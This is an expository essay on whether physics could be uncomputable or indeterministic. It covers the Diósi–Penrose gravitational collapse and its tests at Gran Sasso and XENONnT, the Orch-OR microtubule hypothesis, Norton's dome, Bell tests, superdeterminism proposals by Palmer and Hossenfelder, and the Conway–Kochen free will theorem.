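Penrose also has a reason from outside psychology to suspect that gravity makes physics uncomputable, based on attempts to combine quantum theory with general relativity. Geroch and Hartle (1986), in *Computability and Physical Theories*, asked whether a program can always extract a theory's predictions. They call a number measurable if a technician with raw materials and a finite list of instructions could determine it to any desired accuracy. In the classical theory of solids, π is measurable, because the technician can turn a metal disk on a lathe and divide its circumference by its diameter. The ratio of the lengths of two ready-made rods is not measurable, because somebody could have cut them to any ratio.

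Every computable number is measurable, since a technician can build a computer to calculate it. Geroch and Hartle argue that in familiar theories, every measurable number whose value the theory specifies is also computable. Quantum gravity might be an exception. In one approach, the predicted value of a quantity is a weighted average over all possible four-dimensional spacetimes. A program can approximate each spacetime by gluing together small blocks, much as flat triangles can approximate a sphere, and can improve the approximation by using more blocks. Different assemblies of blocks can have the same overall shape, and the average should include each shape only once. But no program can decide, for every pair of four-dimensional assemblies, whether they have the same shape.

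This does not prove that the average is uncomputable. Geroch and Hartle give the example of the sum, over all n, of

1/(3<sup>n</sup> × L(n)),

where L(n) is the number of steps that program n takes before it stops, and programs that never stop contribute nothing. Calculating this sum seems to require a solution to the halting problem. In fact, running the first ten programs for a thousand steps each gives the sum to within a hundredth, because a program that is still running by then contributes almost nothing. The average over spacetimes might have a similar shortcut. Physicists might also decide to count the duplicates, or adopt a quite different theory.

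In *Scientific Knowledge from the Perspective of Quantum Cosmology*, Hartle adds that the theorem allows a program to compare all shapes made of fewer than 100 blocks. A more accurate prediction might need 10,000 blocks, and then someone would probably have to invent a new method. Geroch and Hartle think this would be acceptable in physics. The theory would make definite predictions, but working them out would never become routine.

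*The world problem* mentions that Penrose has used the theorem about four-dimensional shapes in an informal argument that the universe is uncomputable. The theorem does little to support his account of the brain, because any uncomputability would be in an average over the shapes of whole universes, and nothing connects that average to events in a neuron. The calculation also assumes that different spacetimes can coexist in a superposition, whereas Penrose thinks such superpositions collapse.

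### A collapse time from gravity

In *On the Gravitization of Quantum Mechanics 1*, Penrose (2014) argues that the rules of quantum theory should change to fit general relativity, whereas most physicists working on quantum gravity want to apply those rules to gravity. He starts from the principle of equivalence, which implies that someone in free fall can treat a uniform gravitational field as absent.

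Jusufi, Singleton and Lobo (2026), in *Spontaneous wave function collapse from non-local gravitational self-energy*, restate the argument. A falling observer and a stationary one describe the same quantum state differently, by a phase that depends on the strength of gravity and contains a term that grows with the cube of time. This does no harm if there is only one gravitational field. But a heavy object in a superposition of two places produces a superposition of two fields, and falling freely in one is not the same as falling freely in the other. Penrose concludes that the superposition has no well-defined way of changing with time. In quantum theory this amounts to an uncertainty in its energy, and an unstable particle whose energy is uncertain by an amount E lasts for roughly ħ/E, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. By analogy, the superposition should last for about

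τ = ħ/E<sub>G</sub>.

Here E<sub>G</sub> is the gravitational self-energy of the difference between the two distributions of mass. Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?*, write it as

E<sub>G</sub> = (G/2) ∫∫ δρ(r) δρ(r′) / |r − r′| d³r d³r′,

where G is Newton's gravitational constant and δρ is the density of matter in one branch of the superposition minus the density in the other. The energy is zero if the two distributions coincide.

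For a uniform ball of mass m and radius a, in a superposition of two places much farther apart than its width, the formula gives E<sub>G</sub> = 6Gm²/(5a). A water droplet with a radius of a thousandth of a millimetre has a mass of about 4.2 × 10<sup>−15</sup> kilograms, so its E<sub>G</sub> is about 1.4 × 10<sup>−33</sup> joules and the superposition should last about 0.075 seconds. The collapse time falls with the fifth power of the radius, so a droplet a tenth as wide would stay in superposition for two hours, and one ten times as wide for less than a millionth of a second. Penrose's convention for the energy makes all these times about 25 times shorter. *A Local Deterministic Model of Quantum Spin Measurement* (Palmer, 1995) cites Penrose's estimate of more than ten million years for a single elementary particle. The formula thus explains why physicists see superpositions of particles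 but not of everyday objects.

*Does gravity induce wavefunction collapse?* (2013) objects that the conflict with relativity begins as soon as the superposition forms. A complete theory therefore has to make sense of the superposition before it collapses, and once it does, the conflict is no longer a reason for collapse. This seems a valid objection to the claim that relativity requires collapse. The formula could still be correct, and an experiment could check it.

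### Diósi's random dynamics

The physicist Lajos Diósi had proposed the same collapse time earlier, by considering how precisely anyone could measure a gravitational field. Unlike Penrose, he also supplied an equation for how collapse happens, in which random noise acts on all matter all the time. This noise destroys superpositions of heavy objects at the rate the formula gives, but it also jostles particles that are not in a superposition of different places.

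Donadi, Piscicchia and colleagues (2021), in *Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse*, show that Penrose's collapse time leads to Diósi's equation if collapse, like radioactive decay, has the same chance of happening at every moment. They call this the simplest assumption, but Penrose has not committed to any detailed dynamics, only to a criterion for how long a superposition lasts.

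A future law of Penrose's kind would probably disturb matter too. Donadi (2022), in *Collapse dynamics are diffusive*, proves that any process that confines objects to one place must also change their momentum, if the process follows the same law everywhere and does not allow signals faster than light. The proof does not fix the size of the disturbance, so a test of Diósi's equation is still not a test of every alternative.

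Diósi and Penrose cannot treat particles as points, because E<sub>G</sub> would then be infinite and collapse instantaneous. They instead spread each particle's mass over a small width, R<sub>0</sub>. A smaller width makes collapse faster and the jostling stronger. With a width of 10<sup>−15</sup> metres, about the size of a nucleus, Diósi's equation would heat a gas by roughly 9 degrees a day, which does not happen.

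Diósi treats R<sub>0</sub> as an unknown constant of nature. Penrose sets it to the actual spread in a particle's position, which is about 5 × 10<sup>−12</sup> metres for nuclei in a germanium crystal at the temperature of liquid nitrogen. Combining Diósi's equation with Penrose's width gives the parameter-free version of the theory, which has no adjustable numbers.

### Searches for radiation from collapse

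The obvious test is to put a heavy object into a superposition and see how long it lasts. Penrose and three colleagues proposed doing this with a mirror of about 10<sup>−12</sup> kilograms, for which Donadi and colleagues give a collapse time of 0.002 to 0.013 seconds. Nobody has yet combined enough mass, distance and time in one experiment. Experimenters have put a rubidium atom into a superposition of two places half a metre apart, but the atom's mass is only 1.4 × 10<sup>−25</sup> kilograms. They have also put the vibrations of about 10<sup>16</sup> carbon atoms into a superposition, but the displacement was smaller than an atom and the state lasted about a trillionth of a second.

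Diósi's equation allows an easier test. In it, collapse jostles charged particles, which makes them radiate, so ordinary matter should emit faint X-rays and gamma rays. At suitable energies the protons in a nucleus radiate together, so the 32 protons of a germanium nucleus emit 1,024 times as much as a single proton would.

Donadi and colleagues looked for this glow with a germanium detector in the Gran Sasso laboratory, where the mountain above reduces cosmic rays almost a millionfold. In about 62 days they recorded 576 events at energies between 1 and 3.8 million electronvolts. Their simulation of known radioactive sources predicted 506. According to their formula, collapse should add 1.8 × 10<sup>−29</sup>/R<sub>0</sub><sup>3</sup> events, with R<sub>0</sub> in metres. Setting R<sub>0</sub> to Penrose's width gives about 144,000 extra events, far more than the detector recorded, so the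 parameter-free version fails.

The 70 unexplained events are about three times the typical random variation in such a count. If collapse had caused them, R<sub>0</sub> would be about 6.4 × 10<sup>−11</sup> metres, a value that later experiments have excluded. Donadi and colleagues concluded that there is a 95% probability that R<sub>0</sub> is greater than 5.4 × 10<sup>−11</sup> metres, which is about 11 times Penrose's width.

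Arnquist, Avignone, Barabash and colleagues (2022), in *A Search for Spontaneous Radiation from Wavefunction Collapse in the Majorana Demonstrator*, used a detector built to look for a rare type of radioactive decay. They found no sign of collapse radiation between 19,000 and 100,000 electronvolts in 37.5 kilogram-years of data, equivalent to watching 37.5 kilograms of germanium for a year. After a correction and a conversion to Diósi's convention, Curceanu and colleagues put the resulting limit at about 8.7 × 10<sup>−11</sup> metres.

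The strongest limit comes from XENONnT, a dark-matter detector filled with liquid xenon, also at Gran Sasso. In *Challenging Spontaneous Quantum Collapse with XENONnT* (Aprile, Aalbers and colleagues, 2026), the team analysed 1.16 tonne-years of data between 1,000 and 140,000 electronvolts. They accounted for radiation from electrons partly cancelling radiation from protons at these energies. The best fit differed from no signal by 0.2 standard deviations. R<sub>0</sub> must therefore exceed 4.5 × 10<sup>−10</sup> metres, at 95% confidence.

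Diósi's equation could still be correct if R<sub>0</sub> is larger than that, but if R<sub>0</sub> were too large, collapse would be too slow to explain why people never see superpositions. Aprile and colleagues cite calculations for objects about a hundredth of a millimetre across. If such objects must collapse within a hundredth of a second, roughly the shortest time the eye can resolve, R<sub>0</sub> can be at most about 10<sup>−7</sup> metres. By this reasoning, the largest allowed value is about 200 times the smallest.

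All three limits assume that the noise in Diósi's equation is equally strong at every relevant frequency. Noise that is weaker at high frequencies could still cause collapse but would produce less of the radiation these detectors measure. Curceanu and colleagues, who include Diósi and other members of the Gran Sasso team, stress that the experiments did not test Penrose's collapse time, because his argument alone predicts no radiation. Jusufi and colleagues propose a deterministic version of gravitational collapse and argue that the Gran Sasso result does not constrain it.

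Only an experiment with an actual superposition could test Penrose's criterion directly. In *Quantum state reduction via gravity, and possible tests using Bose-Einstein Condensates*, Fuentes and Penrose suggest using ultracold atoms that behave as a single quantum object. *Probing the quantum motion of a macroscopic mechanical oscillator* (2025) describes a vibrating device linked to a superconducting circuit. The device could reach the range where gravitational collapse might be visible if R<sub>0</sub> is about the size of a nucleus. These tests need fewer assumptions than the radiation searches.

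### Microtubules and consciousness

Gravitational collapse can affect a decision only if a superposition in the brain lasts long enough to collapse in this way. The anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff suggested that this happens in microtubules, hollow protein filaments that help cells keep their shape and move material around. In orchestrated objective reduction, the theory he developed with Penrose, proteins in microtubules across large areas of the brain share a superposition. When gravity collapses it, the outcome changes the strength of connections between neurons, and the person has a moment of conscious experience. *Consciousness the brain and spacetime geometry* adds that the selection between the possible outcomes is uncomputable.

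The water droplet's superposition would collapse in about a tenth of a second, which is also a plausible time for a conscious event. To collapse that quickly, a superposition in the microtubules would need as much gravitational self-energy as the droplet has when it is in two separate places at once. The microtubules would have to maintain it at body temperature, surrounded by moving water molecules and ions. In a process called decoherence, each collision carries away information about where the proteins are, which spoils the superposition much as a measurement would.

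The physicist Max Tegmark estimated in 2000 that decoherence would destroy a superposition in a microtubule within about 10<sup>−13</sup> seconds. Scott Hagan, Hameroff and Jack Tuszyński replied in 2002 that Tegmark had analysed a different model from theirs. They corrected the distance between the superposition's branches and the electrical properties of the proteins, and got 10<sup>−5</sup> to 10<sup>−4</sup> seconds. That is still a thousand to ten thousand times too short for a collapse that takes a tenth of a second. They suggested that ordered water, a layer of ions around the microtubule and a natural form of error correction might protect the superposition for long enough. Their reply shows that Tegmark's figure depends on the model, but not that a superposition lasts long enough in a living neuron.

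Anirban Bandyopadhyay's group in Japan reported quantum effects in microtubules at body temperature. Penrose found these early reports encouraging but called them preliminary. In 2023 Aarat Kalra and colleagues found that energy from absorbed light travels about 6.6 nanometres through microtubules, farther than they had expected, and that two anaesthetics shorten this distance. That distance is about the size of one protein, whereas the theory needs a superposition across much of the brain.

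In 2024, Sana Khan, Michael Wiest and colleagues tested whether microtubules play a part in anaesthesia by giving rats epothilone B, a drug that stabilises microtubules, and then the anaesthetic gas isoflurane. The treated rats took an average of 69 seconds longer to lose the reflex that turns them upright. Losing this reflex is a standard sign of unconsciousness in animals. The result is evidence that microtubules affect how isoflurane works, but much weaker evidence for quantum consciousness. Microtubules also help move material within neurons, so a drug that alters them could delay anaesthesia by ordinary chemical means. Neither experiment looked for gravitational collapse.

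The radiation searches test the theory only if collapse in microtubules follows Diósi's equation. In 2022 Maaneli Derakhshani, Diósi, Curceanu and colleagues examined that version of the theory and found it highly implausible. Hameroff and Penrose can still appeal to another law of collapse, but they have not specified one.

### The missing uncomputable rule

If an experiment found superpositions collapsing exactly when Penrose's formula predicts, that would be a major discovery about quantum theory, but it would not show that collapse is uncomputable. The formula gives only the time of collapse, which a program can calculate. Diósi's equation makes the outcome random, with odds that a program can also calculate. The equation of Jusufi and colleagues is deterministic and has no apparent feature that would stop a program from calculating its results.

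Penrose wants a theory in which a "subtle non-computational decision" replaces the random choice in quantum collapse. Randomness would not be enough for him, because a sequence of coin tosses can be uncomputable without helping anyone recognise mathematical truths. The outcomes of collapse would have to carry information that guides the brain towards correct answers. He does not explain how they could do this, and he admits that it is hard to imagine how to build such an ability into a physical theory.

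In *Shadows of the Mind*, Penrose suggested that the law need not be as powerful as an oracle for the halting problem. Copeland and colleagues accept that this is coherent, since logicians have found problems that no program can solve but that are easier than the halting problem. But they point out that Copeland's objection about oracle machines also applies to a law of this strength.

Palmer's model comes closer to a written rule. It represents the measurement of a particle's spin, which has two possible results, as a deterministic motion that settles into one of two patterns. Every starting point that leads to one pattern has points arbitrarily close to it that lead to the other. When Palmer simulated the motion more and more accurately, the predicted result kept switching between the two.

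He calls the result "physically uncomputable", meaning that no computer could work it out within the universe's limits on time and energy. This is only a practical limit. As with the doubling map, a program given enough digits of the starting point can follow the motion for any finite time, so the model is consistent with the bold thesis. The odds of each result are also computable.

The radiation searches could not have detected an uncomputable rule. They measure how strongly collapse disturbs matter, and an uncomputable choice between outcomes could produce exactly the same radiation as a random one. A brain could also be unpredictable for other reasons. Scott Aaronson has proposed a rival account in which quantum effects limit prediction without uncomputable physics.

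## Bell tests and whether determinism can be tested

Diósi's equation makes quantum outcomes random, while Palmer's 1995 model makes them deterministic. Experiments on entangled particles, called Bell tests, exclude a large class of deterministic theories but not all of them, though people often cite the tests as proof that quantum outcomes are random. Even in classical physics, it is hard to say what observation could settle whether the universe is deterministic.

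### Classical physics with an open future

In 2003 the philosopher John Norton described a case in which Newton's laws do not fix what happens next. A ball sits motionless at the exact top of a frictionless dome. At a distance r from the top, measured along the surface, the dome has dropped by a height proportional to r<sup>3/2</sup>. In suitable units, Newton's second law for the ball is

d²r/dt² = √r.

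In one solution, the ball stays at the top forever. But for any time T, the ball can also rest until T and then slide off, with r = (t − T)<sup>4</sup>/144. Its acceleration is then (t − T)²/12, which equals √r, so the ball obeys the law at every moment, including T itself, when both the force and the acceleration are zero. The laws and the initial state do not determine when the ball moves or in which direction, or give probabilities for either.

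The equation has more than one solution because the force changes infinitely fast with distance at the top, where the dome is infinitely curved. No surface made of atoms has this shape, and nobody could place a ball exactly at the top and exactly at rest, so Norton's example gives no reason to expect real balls to move spontaneously. Some philosophers conclude that the dome is not a proper Newtonian system. The example does show that Newtonian mechanics is deterministic only if it excludes certain shapes and forces.

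The physicist Nicolas Gisin has a more general objection, to the exact data that Laplace gave his demon. In classical physics a particle's position is a real number, and a typical real number has infinitely many digits that follow no rule. Gisin argues that a finite region of space cannot contain infinitely much information, so the distant digits do not exist yet. In a chaotic system these digits soon matter. In the doubling map, for example, the thousandth binary digit of the starting value determines which half of the range the state is in after 999 steps. If that digit does not exist at the start, the later state is not yet determined. Gisin and Flavio Del Santo have described a version of classical mechanics in which each distant digit has only a tendency to become 0 or 1, and becomes definite later.

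Gisin may be right that physical systems do not have infinitely precise initial conditions, but finite information does not imply indeterminism. For example, a finite grid in the Game of Life contains limited information, and its rule fixes every later state. To get indeterminism, Gisin also has to assume that the missing digits arise by chance and not by a rule. No measurement could confirm this, because his version of mechanics and the usual one give the same predictions for every measurement.

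### One set of data, two kinds of model

The philosophers Patrick Suppes (1993) and Charlotte Werndl (2009) used results about chaotic systems to show that a deterministic model and a random one can fit the same data. A simple example is the doubling map, which repeatedly doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole-number part. Suppose an instrument shows only whether the state is below 1/2, which is the same as showing its first binary digit. If the state starts at 0.1011…, the instrument shows 1, 0, 1, 1 and so on. If starting values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, every sequence of n readings has probability 1/2<sup>n</sup>, the same as for n tosses of a fair coin. No statistical test of the readings can therefore distinguish the map from the coin.

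A better instrument might show three digits at a time, reading 101 and then 011. An observer would notice that each reading begins with the last two digits of the one before. But the new third digit would still behave like a coin toss, so the data would also fit a random model that shifts the digits and adds a random one at the end. The same is true for an instrument of any finite precision.

A deterministic model can also describe a random process. It assumes that the whole sequence of outcomes existed from the beginning and that each step only reveals the next one. Such a model explains nothing, because it is little more than a complete list of events. Werndl argues that evidence from outside the data can favour one model over another. For instance, other observations support Newton's laws so strongly that physicists reasonably treat a real coin toss as deterministic.

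### Bell's inequality

In 1964 the physicist John Bell found a way to use experimental data to rule out many deterministic theories at once. Most experiments use the CHSH inequality, a version of Bell's result that John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt published in 1969.

A source repeatedly produces pairs of entangled photons, which share a single quantum state even when they are far apart. One photon of each pair goes to Alice and the other to Bob. Each of them sets a polariser to one of two angles and records +1 if the photon passes through and −1 if the polariser absorbs it. Suppose that hidden variables, which are facts about the photons that the quantum state leaves out, fix all the results in advance. Let A and A′ be the results that Alice's photon would give at her two angles, and B and B′ the results that Bob's would give. Suppose also that Alice's results do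 not depend on Bob's choice of angle, or Bob's on hers. For each pair,

AB + AB′ + A′B − A′B′ = A(B + B′) + A′(B − B′).

B and B′ are either equal or opposite, so one of the brackets is zero and the other is 2 or −2. The whole expression is therefore 2 or −2 for every pair. Let E be the average product of the two results for a given combination of angles. Then

S = E(a, b) + E(a, b′) + E(a′, b) − E(a′, b′)

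must lie between −2 and 2.

Quantum theory predicts a larger value of S. For a common type of entangled pair, the average product is cos 2θ, where θ is the angle between the polarisers. If Alice chooses between 0° and 45°, and Bob between 22.5° and −22.5°, the angle is 22.5° in three of the four combinations, which gives an average of 0.707, and 67.5° in the fourth, which gives −0.707. S is the sum of the first three averages minus the fourth, so it is 4 × 0.707, or about 2.83.

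Quantum theory predicts that the two photons' measurement results agree 85.4% of the time at each of the first three combinations of settings and disagree 85.4% of the time at the fourth. Results fixed in advance can agree at the first three and disagree at the fourth for at most three of the four combinations, so they fit this pattern at most 75% of the time on average.

The proof also assumes measurement independence, which means that the choice of what to measure is uncorrelated with the hidden variables. This assumption is needed because Alice and Bob can measure each pair at only one combination of angles, so the four averages come from four different samples of pairs. The inequality applies to their data only if all four samples contain the same mix of hidden variables.

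The proof does not require determinism. *Bell Meets General Philosophers of Science* (Kitajima, 2025) lists the assumptions in a form that also allows for chance. Given the hidden variables, neither the setting nor the result on one side may affect the probabilities on the other, and measurement independence must hold. A local theory with chance is subject to the same limit of 2, because its predictions are averages over those of local deterministic theories.

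### The experiments of 2015 and the light of quasars

Alain Aspect and colleagues measured a clear violation of the inequality in 1982, but for decades every experiment left at least one loophole open. If the two sides were too close together, a signal could in principle travel from one to the other during the measurement. If the detectors missed many photons, the ones they caught might not be typical. In 2015 three teams each closed both loopholes in a single experiment.

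Bas Hensen and colleagues in Delft used electrons in two diamonds 1.3 kilometres apart. Each electron emitted a photon entangled with it, and the two photons met at a station between the diamonds, where a particular signal showed that the electrons were now entangled with each other. Every electron then gave a result when measured, so no particles were missed. Both sides chose their settings and finished measuring in less than the roughly 4.3 microseconds light takes to travel between the diamonds. The signal was so rare that the team obtained only 245 trials in 220 hours. They measured S as 2.42 ± 0.20. The probability of such a strong violation under local hidden variables was at most 3.9%.

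The other two teams used photons and very efficient detectors, and tested a related inequality. Marissa Giustina and colleagues in Vienna placed their measuring stations 58 metres apart and put the corresponding probability at no more than 3.74 × 10<sup>−31</sup>. Lynden Shalm and colleagues in Boulder, Colorado, placed theirs 184 metres apart and obtained 2.3 × 10<sup>−7</sup>, after allowing for the possibility that a local theory could partly predict their settings. The Delft result alone is weak evidence, but the three experiments together leave little doubt.

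All three relied on random number generators, which might have been correlated with the particles through some common cause shortly before each experiment. In 2018 Dominik Rauch and colleagues reported a test on the island of La Palma in which any such cause would have to be far older. Two large telescopes collected light from quasars, the very bright centres of distant galaxies. The measurement setting on each side depended on whether the latest quasar photon was redder or bluer than a chosen wavelength. The light had left one quasar about 7.8 billion years ago and the other about 12.2 billion years ago. The result exceeded the limit for local hidden variables by 9.3 standard deviations, though ruling them out also requires assuming that the detected photons were typical.

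*The Quantum Measurement Problem* (2025) describes such tests as attempts to close the "freedom-of-choice" loophole. The tests cannot close it completely, because the quasars and the laboratory share a past. Kitajima points out that the settings and the hidden variables might have been correlated since the Big Bang.

Other experimenters let people choose the settings. In November 2016, about 100,000 volunteers played an online game that encouraged them to enter unpredictable zeros and ones. Their roughly 97 million choices controlled the settings in 13 experiments in 12 laboratories, and the results again contradicted local hidden variables. People are bad at imitating randomness, so a psychologist could probably have predicted some of the choices. The choices were still useful because a choice can be predictable, or even fully determined, without being correlated with a photon in a distant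 laboratory.

Bell tests rule out local hidden-variable theories, whether deterministic or probabilistic, if measurement independence holds. A deterministic theory can still be consistent with the results if it gives up locality or measurement independence.

### Three ways to keep determinism

Bohmian mechanics, which Louis de Broglie proposed in 1927 and David Bohm developed in 1952, gives up locality. Particles always have definite positions, and the quantum state ψ guides them. The velocity of particle k is

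dQ<sub>k</sub>/dt = (ħ/m<sub>k</sub>) Im(∇<sub>k</sub>ψ/ψ),

where m<sub>k</sub> is its mass and the right-hand side depends on where all the other particles are at that moment. Alice's choice of angle can therefore affect Bob's photon instantly, however far away it is. Waegell and McQueen (2025), in *From statistical dependence to the space of possible superdeterministic theories*, note that the theory, as physicists usually understand it, keeps measurement independence.

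If the starting positions are distributed according to |ψ|², Bohmian mechanics gives the same probabilities as standard quantum mechanics. Its defenders have shown that nobody inside such a universe can then learn the positions well enough to predict outcomes better than those probabilities allow, or use the instant influence to send a message. In this theory, quantum outcomes are fully determined but no more predictable than if they were random. The theory conflicts with the spirit of relativity, because an instant influence requires a fact about which distant events happen at the same time, and relativity contains no such fact. Bohmians usually add one, but no experiment could detect it.

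The many-worlds interpretation, which Hugh Everett proposed in 1957, keeps only Schrödinger's equation and is therefore deterministic. It can also be local, because Bell's proof assumes that each measurement has a single result, and in many-worlds every possible result occurs in some branch. But a complete description of the future would not tell Alice which result she will see, because one later version of her will see +1 and another will see −1.

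This makes it hard to say what a probability of 85.4% means. Waegell and McQueen consider a million quantum coins, each with an even chance of heads. Every possible sequence occurs in some branch, including one where every coin lands heads, and people there would infer the wrong laws of physics. Most branches have roughly equal numbers of heads and tails, but counting branches is not enough for coins with uneven odds. Everett's defenders have to explain why some branches should matter more than others, and philosophers still dispute whether they have succeeded.

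Superdeterminism keeps locality and single results but denies measurement independence. If each pair of photons carries fixed results for all the angles, those results break the quantum pattern for at least one of the four combinations of angles. If Alice and Bob's choices are uncorrelated with the photons, and they use all four combinations equally often, they must see the pattern broken at least 25% of the time. According to quantum theory, they see this only 14.6% of the time. A superdeterminist attributes the difference to a correlation between the settings and the photons, which makes the combinations that break the pattern come up less often than they otherwise would. A stronger correlation could keep those combinations from ever coming up and raise S to 4, so denying measurement independence does not by itself explain why S is 2.83.

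Bell knew about this possibility. In 1990 he wrote that he did not expect to see a serious theory of this kind, because ordinary deterministic chaos should make the settings random enough, though he had no theorem to prove it. In 2023 Gerardo Ciepielewski, Elias Okon and Daniel Sudarsky published a local model that reproduces the predictions of quantum mechanics. In their model, every point of space contains an entire Bohmian universe, and all these universes start out identical. The state at the photons' source therefore already contains the settings Alice and Bob will choose. The model shows that superdeterminism is possible, though its inventors do not regard it as a serious rival to the usual interpretations.

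### Whether superdeterminism is a conspiracy

Shimony, Horne and Clauser objected in 1976 that anyone can blame an unwelcome result on a hidden factor that controlled the random choices, and that scientists who took such suspicions seriously could learn nothing from experiments. Cafiero, Molinari and Hance (2026), in *The Burden of Fundamentality*, recount the philosopher Tim Maudlin's version of this objection, in which an apologist for the tobacco industry claims that a common cause makes people both smoke and get cancer. When randomised trials on animals show that smoke causes cancer, he replies that the randomisation must have put the cancer-prone animals in the smoking group.

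Defenders answer that measurement independence fails only for very special variables. Giacomo Andreoletti and Louis Vervoort argued in 2022 that the hidden variables belong to an ultimate theory of everything, and that independence still obviously holds for everyday properties such as the health of a mouse. Cafiero and colleagues object that this reply assumes that superdeterminism is fundamental, which its defenders ought to show. They conclude that this kind of superdeterminism is more metaphysics than science. Jonte Hance, one of Cafiero's co-authors, has himself published models that violate measurement independence.

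Waegell and McQueen agree with the defenders that a restricted failure is logically possible. If the same coin tosses assigned patients to groups in a drug trial and chose the angles in a Bell test, the patients could be a fair sample even though the photons were not. But they think superdeterminists still have to explain the exception.

They also argue that every superdeterministic theory is conspiratorial, because nature would systematically deceive experimenters. From past experience, Alice would think she could have measured the same photons at a different angle. According to superdeterminism, if she had chosen a different angle, the photons would have been different too. Andreoletti and Vervoort reply that, given the results of Bell tests, this is exactly what one should expect if nature is local. Their reply shows that superdeterminism is consistent, but it gives no independent reason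 to believe it.

*On measurement, superdeterminism, free will, and contextuality* (Waegell, 2026) uses a pack of cards to illustrate why the deception would be so hard to detect. If people divided a pack face down into two piles and always got one all red and one all black, they would notice when they turned the cards over, and would stop trusting that way of dividing the pack. In a superdeterministic theory, a similar correlation can affect properties that nobody can see, even though the method of selection has passed every available check.

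The comparison with the tobacco industry is fair when someone only asserts that the settings and photons are correlated, because that claim could be used to explain away any result. It is less fair to a theory with a definite law that predicts a value of 2.83 and could fail other tests. Two physicists have recently proposed theories meant to be of this kind.

### Proposed tests of superdeterminism

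Palmer (2026), in *Impossible Counterfactuals, Discrete Hilbert Space and Bell's Theorem*, distinguishes the angle an experimenter selects with limited accuracy from the exact angle of the apparatus. Nobody controls the exact angle, because even a passing gravitational wave changes it slightly. Palmer proposes that measurement independence holds for the selected angles but fails for the exact ones.

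In Palmer's theory, quantum states exist only for measurements in which certain numbers are fractions with a huge but fixed denominator. In a Bell test, the cosine of the angle between the two exact settings must be such a fraction. The proof of Bell's original inequality needs results for all three pairings of three directions on the same pair of particles, so all three cosines must be fractions. The three directions also form a very thin triangle on a sphere, and Palmer's rules require one of its angles, in degrees, to be a fraction too. But a theorem by the mathematician Ivan Niven shows that an angle and its cosine can both be fractions only in a few cases, such as 60° and 90°. Palmer infers that at least one of the three measurements almost always has no defined result, and that Bell's proof therefore does not apply. Experimenters can still select any angle they like, because every small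 range of angles contains many permitted ones.

Such a theory seems very fragile, because there are irrational numbers arbitrarily close to every fraction. Palmer replies that ordinary distance is the wrong measure of how similar two possible worlds are. He uses p-adic distance instead, by which two whole numbers are close if their difference is divisible by a high power of a prime number p. This distance is not defined for irrational real numbers, so they are not close to fractions in this sense.

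Waegell and McQueen examined Palmer's 2024 version and concluded that it is neither local nor superdeterministic. If Alice and Bob are both free to choose, and the state of the world has to fit both choices, something must combine information from two distant places. The objection seems to apply to the new version too, because the exact settings on the two sides have to fit together. Palmer calls such laws "holistic" and denies that they are nonlocal.

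Palmer's theory makes a testable prediction, set out in *Rational Quantum Mechanics* (2025). In standard quantum mechanics, describing n quantum bits takes 2<sup>n+1</sup> − 2 numbers. In Palmer's theory, those quantum bits contain only n × L bits of information, where L is the fixed denominator. Once n exceeds roughly the base-2 logarithm of L, there is less than one bit for each number. Palmer estimates L from gravity, using the same self-energy that appears in Penrose's collapse time. He gets a limit of 200 to 400 quantum bits for current technology and no more than about 1,000 for any technology.

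Shor's factoring algorithm uses the full range of quantum states, so it should lose its advantage beyond this limit. Palmer therefore predicts that no quantum computer will factor a 2,048-bit number of the kind used in encryption, unless an ordinary computer can too. The University of Oxford's *Rational quantum mechanics* reported in March 2026 that the test might be possible within a few years.

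If a quantum computer factors such a number and ordinary computers cannot, Palmer's theory is wrong. A failure would be harder to interpret, because engineers might not have removed enough noise. Even a proven limit would not establish superdeterminism. Palmer mentions that the physicist Paul Davies had already suggested a limit of about 400 quantum bits, based on how much information the universe can hold.

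*How Gravity Can Explain the Collapse of the Wavefunction* (Hossenfelder, 2025) proposes a different model, which assumes that matter and its gravitational field are ultimately the same thing and so cannot become entangled with each other. As a result, a heavy object in two places at once departs more and more from Schrödinger's equation. The histories that occur are those that keep the total departure small, up to and including the measurement. Suppose a photon reaches a half-silvered mirror, and detectors further along would amplify its two paths into a superposition of large objects. The departure is smallest if the photon takes a single path from the mirror onwards. The photon's behaviour at the mirror therefore depends on the later measurement, which violates measurement independence.

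An earlier model by Sandro Donadi and Hossenfelder made the photon collapse gradually on its way to the detector, but this required energy to move faster than light. The new model avoids this by making the collapse happen at the mirror. Hossenfelder admits she picked the distribution of the hidden variables because it gives the right quantum probabilities, not because it follows from a deeper theory.

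The model predicts that a superposition involving about 0.2 nanograms of displaced matter will collapse in about a second, provided the displacement is larger than an atomic nucleus. Comparable vibrating devices currently stay in a quantum state for only milliseconds, so a test would need heavier or more stable ones. Hossenfelder is less optimistic than Palmer about testing the idea with quantum computers. She estimates that this would take at least 10<sup>17</sup> superconducting quantum bits, because so little mass moves in each one. If experimenters observed the predicted collapse, it would support some role for gravity, but not superdeterminism in particular. Hossenfelder expects most departures from the standard approach to quantum gravity to give a similar collapse time.

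Waegell and McQueen, writing a few weeks before both proposals appeared, found the earlier suggestions for tests unconvincing. They call superdeterminism "pre-scientific" but see no conclusive reason to abandon it. Kitajima compares it with the view that keeps measurement independence and gives up locality in some form, and finds that superdeterminism currently does worse on all the criteria used, which philosophers have proposed for choosing between theories. Kitajima also suggests studying theories in which measurement independence fails only partly, by an amount stated in bits. This seems sensible because an experiment can limit a correlation of a stated size and origin, although it can't exclude every possible correlation, since whatever determines its settings could itself be correlated with what it measures.

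### The free will theorem

In 2006 the mathematicians John Conway and Simon Kochen published what they called the free will theorem, and in 2009 they strengthened it. The theorem concerns particles whose squared spin, measured in three perpendicular directions, is always 1 in two of them and 0 in the third. Nobody can assign 0s and 1s in advance to a certain set of 33 directions without breaking this rule somewhere. When two of these particles are entangled, Alice and Bob get the same result whenever they measure the same direction.

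Conway and Kochen proved that if the past does not determine which measurements two experimenters choose, and neither particle's result can depend on the distant experimenter's choice, then the past cannot determine the particles' results either. They summed this up by saying that if people have free will, elementary particles have a small share of it too.

The theorem does not show that anyone has free will. "Free" here means only that the past does not fix what happens, which would also be true of an atom that decays at random. One of the theorem's assumptions is that people are free in this sense, and a determinist can reject it. The weaker assumption that people's choices are uncorrelated with the particles would be enough. The theorem then excludes local deterministic theories, which Bell's theorem had already excluded. Sheldon Goldstein and three colleagues made this point in 2010,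 and also argued that Conway and Kochen were wrong to claim that the theorem rules out theories with chance.

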